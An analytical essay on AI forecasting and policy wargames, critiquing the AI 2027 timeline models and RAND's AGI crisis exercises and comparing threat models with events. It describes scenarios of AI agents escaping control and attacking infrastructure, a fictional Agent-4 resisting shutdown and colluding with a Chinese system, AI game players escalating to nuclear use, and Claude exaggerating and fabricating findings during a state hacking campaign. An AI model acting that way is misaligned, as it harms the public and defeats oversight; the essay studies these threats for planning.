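The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2031, and there is an 80% chance that the event happens after 2027 or never. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape because an event can't happen before now but can be delayed for a very long time. Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is an extreme case, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

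A scenario has to give particular dates, and using the mode is defensible. But the team also called the scenario their "best guess", which most people would take to mean that the dates were about as likely to be too early as too late. Someone deciding whether to fund a five-year research programme needs the whole distribution of possible dates.

### Why write a story at all?

The team says that writing out the whole picture makes them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. A forecaster can say that AI will automate research and that governments will respond without considering which comes first, but the writer of a dated story has to decide, for example, whether the president learns about Agent-2 before or after China steals it. The team compares this to the American military's war games over Taiwan, which are useful even though no game predicts the war correctly.

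They also argue that concrete predictions, unlike vague claims about the future, can later be checked and shown to be wrong. To encourage disagreement, they offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

Such alternatives can work a little like experiments. A variant that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026 makes two main changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights and forms an alliance with a Chinese system. The dates stay the same so that readers can see the effect of the other changes. The result is still one writer's judgement about what would follow, but readers can identify exactly where they disagree with it.

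### The dispute over the timeline model

The forecast date for the superhuman coder came from a model based on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In early 2025 the best systems had a time horizon of about 15 minutes at 80% reliability.

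Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who wrote the timelines forecast, each gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings take 29 months on this curve, and the next ten take only another 10 months. All the doublings together, however many there are, take:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

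After 45 months, therefore, the horizon is infinite.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, mainly criticizes the curve used to project AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete. Because the curve always reaches infinity at the same time, the starting point hardly matters. When one Reddit user changed the initial horizon in the full model from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

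The choice of finishing point also has little effect on the forecast, although the disagreement about it should have made the forecast much less certain. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six weeks, and Lifland thought it would need ten years. The second is about 80 times the first in working hours, but the curve gets from one to the other in less than eight months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take more than two years.

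Lifland and Jurkovic explained the shape by suggesting that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, since a person who can manage a project for a week needs few extra skills to manage it for a year. titotal doubted this, particularly for AI systems that learn from examples, because the internet has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Neither side had measurements that could settle the disagreement.

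The model also fit past data poorly. titotal ran it backwards and found it implied that AI research in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was between 3% and 30%. METR had only eleven data points, and two curves with three adjustable numbers each matched them about equally well, yet by 2030 one reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. Across six curves, each with some plausible rationale, the superhuman coder arrived within a year, in ten years, or never, depending on the curve.

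The forecasters preferred a second method, which started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and added estimates of the remaining gaps between benchmarks and real work. titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the curve they had fitted to the benchmark scores. A graph the team had shared widely also turned out not to come from the model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked their critic, titotal, paid a $500 bounty and agreed to correct several mistakes, including the graph, but they didn't accept the larger conclusion. They argued that a forecast of AI has to include important effects even where nobody has data on them, that adjusting a fitted curve by judgement is reasonable, and that their model was still the best available. They said their other assumptions gave a better than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 even without the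 accelerating curve. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

I find titotal's criticism of the curve convincing, but it doesn't show that 2027 was a bad guess. If forecasters choose a curve because it looks right to them, the graph records their intuitions, which may be good, but it isn't separate evidence for them. titotal offered no rival forecast and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Planners use scenario sets to find such plans.

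### The model that replaced it

In July 2025 the team moved their median for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half. In December they replaced the model. The new one has three stages, which end with:

- an automated coder, able to replace a company's whole programming staff;
- an AI researcher that also matches the best human at choosing and interpreting experiments;
- superintelligence, if the systems can keep improving themselves.

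Progress can slow in the last stage if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the systems' ability to find them. It then stays slow until the company has more computing power.

The new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the shift to more careful modelling of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less of it to new evidence about AI. Users of the original forecast should find this sobering, because the same people moved the date by years using largely the same evidence.

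In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counted 33 parameters in the new model. Changing one of them, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This is the same quantity that titotal and the team had argued about.

Kwa's eight-parameter model omits that parameter. It also assumes that AI never automates all of AI research, so people remain the bottleneck. If AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and their labour goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as far, which is twice as far at 50% automation and a hundred times as far at 99%. Kwa's median date for 99% automation was still 2032. He thought only a halt in progress or a deliberate slowdown would delay superhuman AI researchers beyond 2036.

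The general picture therefore depends less on one strange curve. But Kwa based his model on the team's, spent about 15 hours on it and described his inputs as educated guesses. He also couldn't test it on earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

### How the team graded its own predictions

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They scored each numerical prediction, with 1 meaning that actual progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 meaning that it was half as fast. They grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups.

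The results were mixed. The team had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, but the leading American companies were within about two months of each other, whereas the scenario had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

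At 65% of the forecast pace, an event predicted for 21 months after publication would happen after about 32 months. The rapid progress that begins in January 2027 in the story would instead begin around December 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the team updated the grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used about 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) calculate in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that at this pace the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They judged the section on coding in early 2026 to be very accurate, and the next section, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, to be less accurate.

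The two grades aren't fully comparable. For the second, the team removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. The first grade also depended heavily on how the team averaged the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred a lower figure because it considered computing power less informative than what AI systems can do. That seems right, and it didn't favor the team, but an outside grader could have made the opposite choice.

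The standard for grading the forecast was uncertain in places. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the story, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph. The team also had to grade how much AI was speeding up research, which nobody measures well. Part of the shortfall arose because the AI Futures Project had overestimated this speedup for early 2025. It explained that METR hadn't yet published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

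Even a perfect score for 2025 would have been weak support for the accelerating curve. In its simplest form, that curve has the horizon growing 4.3-fold in the first nine months, compared with fourfold under a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, and the two clearly separate only later. The grade covers revenue and test scores and doesn't show whether Agent-4 would turn against its developers, so a grade of 80% doesn't mean the scenario's ending has an 80% chance of happening.

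### The latest forecasts

The team moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August, both moved their dates slightly earlier still.

By then the team relied less on time horizons, partly because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need. They added a method based on company revenue and another, their favourite, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is the speed-up today, *U* is the speed-up an automated coder would provide, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is:

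*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months

Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder and a doubling time of 5 months. These estimates imply a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, until May 2028.

This calculation is much easier to argue about than a model with 33 parameters. Its weak point is the estimate of today's speed-up from AI. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. With his other estimates unchanged, the low value gives spring 2030 and the high one autumn 2027. A careful measurement of how much faster programmers work with AI would therefore help anyone planning around these dates.

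Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer, and this made him slightly more confident. The methods use different data, but he chose the inputs for all of them, and the team admits that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the results the model produced from his own inputs were too confident. He lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

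All these forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, a late arrival won't count against the forecasters, so the dates are harder to check than those in the original story.

### Could a story about a race encourage one?

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, so its effect on readers may matter as much as its accuracy. An American official who stops reading when Chinese spies steal the AI model Agent-2 could conclude that American companies need more money and fewer rules. If Chinese officials read the same pages and expect that reaction, they have a reason to speed up too, and the forecast could help cause the race it describes.

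The team can reply that they called the story a forecast and "not a recommendation or exhortation", and that everybody dies in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing. If they expected a race, leaving it out would also have made the story less accurate. But a reader can believe there is a race without believing that AI systems will turn on their developers, and the natural response is then to try to win. The number of visitors doesn't show how many people read the story that way.

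In July 2026 the AI Futures Project released its next major scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which does recommend a course of action. The project presents it as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In August it followed the scenario with proposals for American regulation to control the pace of AI development.

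## Exercises in which people act out an AI crisis

*AI 2027* relies on its writers' judgment of what each president and chief executive would do. In an exercise, people other than the designers play those parts, and they may do something the designers would never have put in a story. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the researcher Yuna Wong recalls a remark by Thomas Schelling, a Nobel laureate who worked on wargames at RAND. He said that people, however intelligent, can't list the things that haven't occurred to them.

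Most exercises about AI are either race games or crisis exercises. In a race game, players run governments and companies and choose how AI develops, so any crisis results largely from their own decisions. Examples are *Intelligence Rising* and the exercise that the AI Futures Project used while writing *AI 2027*. This design is needed to study how rivalry might lead companies to neglect safety. Testing whether a government could cope with the results of that neglect requires a crisis exercise, in which the designers decide beforehand what the AI systems do and the players decide only how to respond. RAND's "Day After AGI" series has this design.

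### How a race game works

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the early versions of *Intelligence Rising*. The designers spent two years on the game and ran more than 30 events for groups of 3 to 70 people. At first the players could choose their own roles and attempt anything, and the facilitator decided what happened. These games covered subjects as different as espionage and religion, but they varied so much that the designers had trouble finding patterns in them, so they wrote a version with fixed roles and with rules for AI research.

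That version has eight players. Two play the American president and secretary of defense, and two run the Chinese government. The other four play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent (a Chinese technology company).

Each turn begins with negotiation. For example, the American president might offer Alphabet a military contract if it stops publishing its research. The players then choose their actions, some public and some private. Alphabet might announce a new medical product but secretly put most of its researchers to work on a more powerful system. The Chinese defence minister might secretly try to steal the results.

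Dice rolls determine whether the research succeeds. A team rolls one die for each unit of "talent", representing researchers, that it assigns to a project. It must master the earlier technologies on a chart before attempting later ones. The facilitator rules on most other actions, such as the attempted theft, and describes the new state of the world at the start of the next turn. A score called "world chaos" tracks global instability, including the side effects of AI. After the last turn, the facilitator reveals everything that was secret, and the players discuss what surprised them and which rulings they disagree with.

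The rules affect how people play. Suppose a project succeeds if any die shows a six (an invented rule). A team with three dice then succeeds 42% of the time, and a team with six dice 67% of the time, so players have a strong reason to lure away a rival's researchers if they can. Avin and colleagues deliberately made talent scarce to create tension that would push players towards creative solutions. If the rules had let two companies pool their dice without penalty, the same players might have cooperated more.

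The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Several patterns recurred: players stole AI secrets from each other, companies and governments formed national blocs, and agreements to restrain the race were fragile. The facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) goes further, presenting the project as validating the fear that competition will lead people to adopt unsafe technology.

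"Validating" is too strong a word, because the game's designers also facilitated it and wrote the paper about it, and they had records for only 17 of the 43 games, as they acknowledge. The national blocs are also less surprising than they sound. In the eight-player version, each company has one government from its own country and one from a rival country, so the role sheets already suggest an alliance.

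The fragile agreements are harder to explain away. People who give up a day to play a game about AI risk probably care more about safety than the average executive does, and they still had trouble keeping the peace. But betraying an ally in a game is fun and has no consequences afterwards.

A session in Paris shows how easily a facilitator's opinion can become part of the result. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told them that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players chose the ban, but the moderator supplied the link to an invasion. That judgement may be right, but the moderator could have given it without a game. If the dice had then produced a war,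 someone could have reported that a chip ban led to war in the simulation, when the game's only evidence for this was the moderator's judgement.

The AI Futures Project's exercise has the same weakness. A session can last six hours or more, and the game master has to make quick rulings on whatever the players invent. RAND's race game, Tsunami, focuses on relations between countries. Participants play national leaders who try to develop AGI and fit it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) offers lessons about how to design such a game and how nations might behave.

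### A two-hour crisis

RAND first used the "Day After" method to study the spread of nuclear weapons. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how researchers adapted it to cyberattacks in 1995. They ran an exercise about a conflict between Iran and the United States six times in five months, revising it after each run.

The AGI version takes two hours, has two turns, and needs 10 to 16 players, who don't have to prepare. In most American sessions they play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the national security advisor, who chairs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that anything the briefing doesn't mention is the same as today. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios by autumn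 2025. Adding up every player's time gives more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 players per session if each lasted two hours.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of one scenario. In the first turn, an expert tells the players about a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks have hit other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, consider options that their fictional staff have prepared, and agree on advice for the president. A notetaker records the discussion.

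The second turn is set a week later. Investigators now know that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer networks around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want. The players reconsider their earlier advice and decide what to do next.

The designers write the second turn before the first one begins, so players who order a national shutdown of robots in the first turn will still learn in the second that the agents have spread. Fixing the second turn in advance keeps the sessions short and comparable, but prevents them from showing whether any response would have worked.

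In all four sessions, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was behind it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, the players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

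The four groups were much less sure how to carry out their plans. All of them wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn every group wanted to attack the rogue agent, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the agent had probably compromised the communications networks that its whole response depended on. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous robots, since people might also destroy machines that the country needed for its recovery.

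### What the designers wrote in

Robot Insurgency starts from the premise that a rogue AI attacks the United States. The designers chose this premise because the potential harm is so large, while acknowledging that it's unclear how people might lose control of AI. Because the attack was assumed, the sessions are not evidence that one will happen. The players' lack of a plan for such an attack is a finding, however, because nobody had told them to say they had none.

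Many results come partly from the exercise's design and partly from the players' own reasoning. Smith and colleagues report that identifying the attacker "emerged" as a key need, but the designers had withheld the attacker's identity and prompted the players to discuss it. The conflict between the responses to China and to a rogue AI is more informative, because the players had to work it out themselves.

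The call for response plans also needs careful interpretation. RAND designed the series partly to find out which "playbooks" governments need, and notetakers listen for mentions of them, so nearly every session will produce a list of missing playbooks. Which playbooks are on the list is therefore more informative than the fact that a session produced one. A former official who says that no plan exists may be unaware of an existing one, though RAND can check by asking the agency responsible.

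Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025, produced the most aggressive advice. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of the results, describes a scenario in which China develops an AI system that finds and repairs weaknesses in software. American spies begin to lose their access to Chinese networks. A week later, cyberattacks hit Taiwan and American banks, factories and telephone networks. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and several described the choice as "use it or lose it".

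The exercise showed that people in this position, including some former senior officials, may respond to such a deadline by escalating before they know who attacked them. It didn't show that AI would create a deadline, because the designers had written one into the story. The finding about escalation would be useful even if the scenario were unlikely, because a government could decide in advance what proof it needs before it retaliates.

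The Two Moonshots exercise is more informative about its players' beliefs than about how an AI crisis would unfold. In the scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have reached it already and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that across six sessions the players' advice followed from what they believed about AGI. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise identified the questions that would have to be answered to settle this disagreement, chiefly whether the first country to develop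 AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions of an exercise on biological weapons, with 119 participants. The players faced a pandemic that began when somebody accidentally released a virus designed with AI, while several governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need.

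A funder shouldn't conclude from this that surveillance is a better investment than prevention. People dealing with an escaped virus will naturally think about detecting the next one. In a scenario where a terrorist is still ordering DNA, they might have put screening at the top of the list. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected DNA screening and safeguards on AI models, which both work before an outbreak, to remove most of the risk that AI adds.

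*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed the exercise with the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so pressure on the first company was no longer enough.

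The ministers lost time debating whether they had a national crisis or a routine problem, because no one had agreed beforehand on a threshold for a crisis. Agreeing on one takes little effort and doesn't require a belief in AGI, so this is one of the more useful results in the series. The ministers also had to rely on the company's own account of how dangerous its model was. The American players talked mostly about China and the Europeans about a company at home, but they were playing different scenarios, so the comparison is very weak evidence of how the two groups would handle the same crisis.

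RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* presents some of the players' opinions as findings, although the games couldn't test them. It covers seven sessions in which China exploits public anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND says players found that hostile narratives succeed because the target populations already distrust government and AI companies. But no member of such a population took part as a target, so the players, who included former federal officials, law students and academics, were giving their view of how propaganda works. They did experience the difficulty of choosing a response when protest, foreign influence and sabotage look alike, and a game is a reasonable way to study that.

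RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could put people out of work faster than retraining programmes could respond. They also pointed out that income tax revenue would shrink if the economy grew without creating jobs, just as more people needed help. The soundness of the tax argument doesn't depend on the game, so an economist can check it without running another one.

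RAND has published a separate synthesis of 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Remote Control, to explore what institutions would need if public trust, the economy and technical control of AI all came under threat. All five scenarios assume that AGI advances faster than governance, so the games aren't evidence that it will. The two syntheses share a scenario about business and civil society and cover overlapping dates, so some games may appear in both. Adding the two totals to get 52 would probably overstate the evidence.

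Claims from these exercises therefore need different kinds of checking.

| Claim | Where it came from | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents escape and attack infrastructure | The scenario | Threat models and tests of real systems |
| The government has no plan for this | Players' knowledge of government | Ask the agencies responsible |
| Officials would strike before losing access to Chinese networks | Players' choices under a scripted deadline | Repeat the exercise without the deadline |
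| Propaganda works on people who already distrust AI companies | Players' opinions | Experiments or surveys with the public |
| Income tax revenue would shrink | Players' reasoning | An economic model |

### Whether players behave like governments

Some evidence suggests that role play can predict real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast how the parties to a conflict would act. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in another person's position. When people took the roles and dealt with each other, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. One person apparently can't keep track of several rivals who are all reacting to one another.

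This research supports race games more than crisis exercises. In *Intelligence Rising*, people play the Chinese government and its rivals, and each side has to respond to the other. In Robot Insurgency, everyone sits on the same American committee, and the script determines what China and the AI agents do. RAND also tells players that they needn't imitate any past or present official, so they give the advice they consider sensible, which may differ a good deal from what the real committee would do. Even for race games the evidence is indirect, because Green and colleagues could compare their results with what actually happened, and nobody can yet do that for a race to AGI.

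Avin and colleagues also ask players of the free-form game to act unpredictably now and then, so that about one action in ten is something the player considers only 10% likely. If every player managed this, repeated games would give a rough sample of what the players believe could happen. But people are poor at acting randomly, and the sample would still be no more accurate than the players' beliefs.

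The choice of players can matter as much as the scenario. Smith and colleagues list who took part in each session of Robot Insurgency, and the groups were very different:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government officials and staff | 2 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 12 | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, and 11 of those were in the last session. Nine of the 12 people in the third session were junior analysts. Agreement between such different groups is somewhat reassuring. But RAND invited people partly because they knew or cared about AI policy, and a real committee might be less willing to believe that an AI agent had acted by itself. The results of Two Moonshots suggest that the organisers could get different advice from the same scenario by inviting different people.

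Players' roles also affect their judgment. Avin and colleagues cite studies in which people with the same information made different forecasts, or interpreted a briefing differently, depending on their role. Someone who plays the secretary of defense for two hours may attribute an ambiguous attack to China. This distorts the exercise if RAND wants the player's best advice, but it may be realistic if actual defense secretaries do the same.

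Players also risk nothing. They can recommend sabotaging a Chinese computer system knowing that any Chinese retaliation will happen only in the game. In 2026 an essay in War on the Rocks, a publication on military strategy, warned that games give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers don't share. A two-hour session in which a facilitator asks for recommendations may well have this effect, since a recommendation to wait for better evidence leaves little to discuss. This bias is a particular problem for Cyber Surprise, whose main finding is that players were ready to escalate.

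Another objection is that the exercises have no control condition, meaning a similar exercise without AI. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding and Dickson, describes wargames in which American policymakers faced a deadly cyberattack, and finds that policymakers had no coherent way of thinking about cyber conflict. RAND's players may therefore have lacked a plan for large cyberattacks in general, and AI may have made this known problem worse. If RAND had run Robot Insurgency with human hackers in half the sessions, it could say how much of the confusion was due to AI.

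The small number of runs limits what anyone can infer from agreement among them. Suppose half of all groups like these would make a certain recommendation. Four groups in a row would then make it about 6% of the time, so even a unanimous result in Robot Insurgency is compatible with a good deal of disagreement among other groups RAND could have invited. If all 17 recorded games of *Intelligence Rising* had shown the same pattern, that would be strong evidence that at least about 84% of such games would show it. Both calculations assume that the sessions are independent repeats of the same game, but Smith and colleagues made small changes between sessions, and facilitators presumably learn what to expect.

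RAND's main reply is that the goal of the series is, in Girven's words, "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, a gap is worth knowing about even if only one group notices it. The group that questioned whether its communications would still work had found a real weakness in its plan, even though the other three groups didn't raise the issue.

This answers the complaint about small numbers well, although more sessions would still help. If one group in five would notice a particular gap, four sessions have a 59% chance of finding it and ten sessions have an 89% chance. But RAND's researchers sometimes make larger claims. Girven also calls the sessions a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI, and Smith and colleagues hope that enough runs will let them judge which policies are best. The choice of players, the missing comparisons and the fixed second turn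 all matter for those purposes.

A government also can't tell from a list of gaps which one to close first. Smith and colleagues derive seven main capabilities and five playbooks from four sessions, including backup systems for finance, food and health care, a private channel to China and rules for fighting an AI agent. They don't estimate what each would cost or how much it would reduce the harm. A government could begin with the measures that players wanted regardless of who was to blame, since those are useful in more than one kind of crisis. To go further, it would need to know how likely each crisis is, but the exercises assume that the crisis happens.

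Counting how often a need comes up in exercises is not enough to set priorities, because the need may have been built into the scenarios. Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare were all designed to hide who was attacking, so players' trouble identifying the attacker does not strongly support spending on attribution.

### Controlled games and AI players

The essay in War on the Rocks proposes running some wargames as experiments, which it calls analytic wargames. Designers would test a specific hypothesis, change one thing at a time and repeat the game often enough to separate an effect from chance. According to the essay, most games described as analytic have had too few runs, poor controls and no proper measure of error.

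Another article in War on the Rocks describes Tantalus, a game about deterring cyberattacks, which a research team designed to collect data from large numbers of human players. Each player chooses an action before learning what threats the others have made, so the researchers have a record of what the player intended to do before anyone tried to deter them. A free discussion around a table wouldn't provide that record.

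The expense is the main obstacle for exercises that need senior officials. Suppose RAND ran Cyber Surprise with 20 groups of 12 players and told only ten of the groups that American access to Chinese networks was about to disappear. Even if seven of those ten recommended sabotage and only three of the other ten did, the result wouldn't settle whether the deadline mattered, because a difference at least that large would occur about 18% of the time if the deadline had no effect. The exercise would have taken 240 people's time.

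AI systems can play hundreds of games in a few hours, so the essay proposes using them as players. It describes a trial game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. The AI players avoided war in the first version, and again when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was instead told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

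An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Other commentators blamed such results on the models' training texts, which contain much more about threats and coercion than about calming a crisis. The essay suggests that the goals in the game may be responsible instead. It reports only a few runs of each version, and its game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since his players had set goals and chose from a menu of moves. The essay acknowledges that it can't determine which explanation is right.

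If they are right about goals, the same applies to people. A facilitator who opens by asking how the United States can keep its lead over China may get different advice from one who asks how to avoid a war, even with the same players and crisis.

Running an exercise more times wouldn't make AI players a good substitute for officials. The essay compares a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives a precise but wrong weight even if the same steak is weighed a hundred times. Using several models helps only if they don't share the bias, and models trained on similar texts may well share it. The essay therefore proposes calibrating AI players against something outside the models, for example by having people and AI systems play the same short game and seeing where their choices differ.

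The essay acknowledges that games played only by AI reveal more about the models than about how people would fight a war. It argues that they are still worth running because officials will probably make more decisions with AI advice. If a model tends to recommend escalation when given a competitive goal, a government should find that out before using it in a crisis.

RAND could make useful comparisons without AI players. Smith and colleagues propose rerunning Robot Insurgency with players who can identify the attacker quickly, or with a government that has already invested in protecting its infrastructure. If players who identify the attacker quickly still can't agree on what to do, better attribution is probably a lower priority than the first four sessions suggested.

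## How the predicted pathways compare with events

Analysts can now compare parts of their threat models with events, although an event that resembles a predicted pathway is not always a fair test of the model. In July 2026, staff at two companies had to work out for themselves that AI agents had carried out an attack, whereas players in RAND's exercises learn this from a script. By then, hackers had also used AI to run most of an espionage campaign, and researchers had tested whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory.

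For a fair test, somebody must have written the pathway down before the event. The steps must also be specific enough to turn out wrong. "AI will help hackers" can hardly fail, but "AI will let one group attack thirty organisations at once" can. Finally, the event must be something that other explanations wouldn't have predicted equally well. Probability theory makes this last condition precise. For a threat model H and an event E:

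odds of H after E = odds of H before E × (chance of E if H is true) / (chance of E if H is false)

Suppose an analyst gives a threat model a 20% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 4. Seeing an event that is 80% likely if the model is right and 10% likely if it is wrong multiplies those odds by eight, to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the event is 80% likely either way, the analyst should stay at 20%, however closely the event resembles the predicted pathway.

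### Cyber misuse

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using its coding assistant, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state and targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

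The company estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

In one campaign, AI carried out nearly every stage of attacks on real organisations, from studying the target to sorting the stolen data. The campaign supports counting attempts separately in a risk model, because a small team can run many attacks at once if each needs only a few minutes of a person's attention.

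Nobody knows how much the AI added to the campaign. Anthropic doesn't estimate the losses, and the same group might have broken into some of the same organisations without AI. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups could now do something similar, but the campaign is weak evidence for that because these attackers were well funded and well organised.

The case Anthropic reported in November 2025 isn't a clean test of any earlier prediction. Anthropic says it had recently argued that AI had become useful for cyber operations, and had predicted that these abilities would keep developing. That prediction was so broad that it was unlikely to be wrong. SaferAI's espionage scenario was much more specific, but SaferAI published it in December 2025, a month after Anthropic's report.

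The language model that supplied estimates for SaferAI's scenario had suggested that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Anthropic found some of this in practice. Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made things up, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. They still got into several organisations, and without a similar campaign run by people alone to compare it with, nobody can say whether the errors wasted more time than the AI saved.

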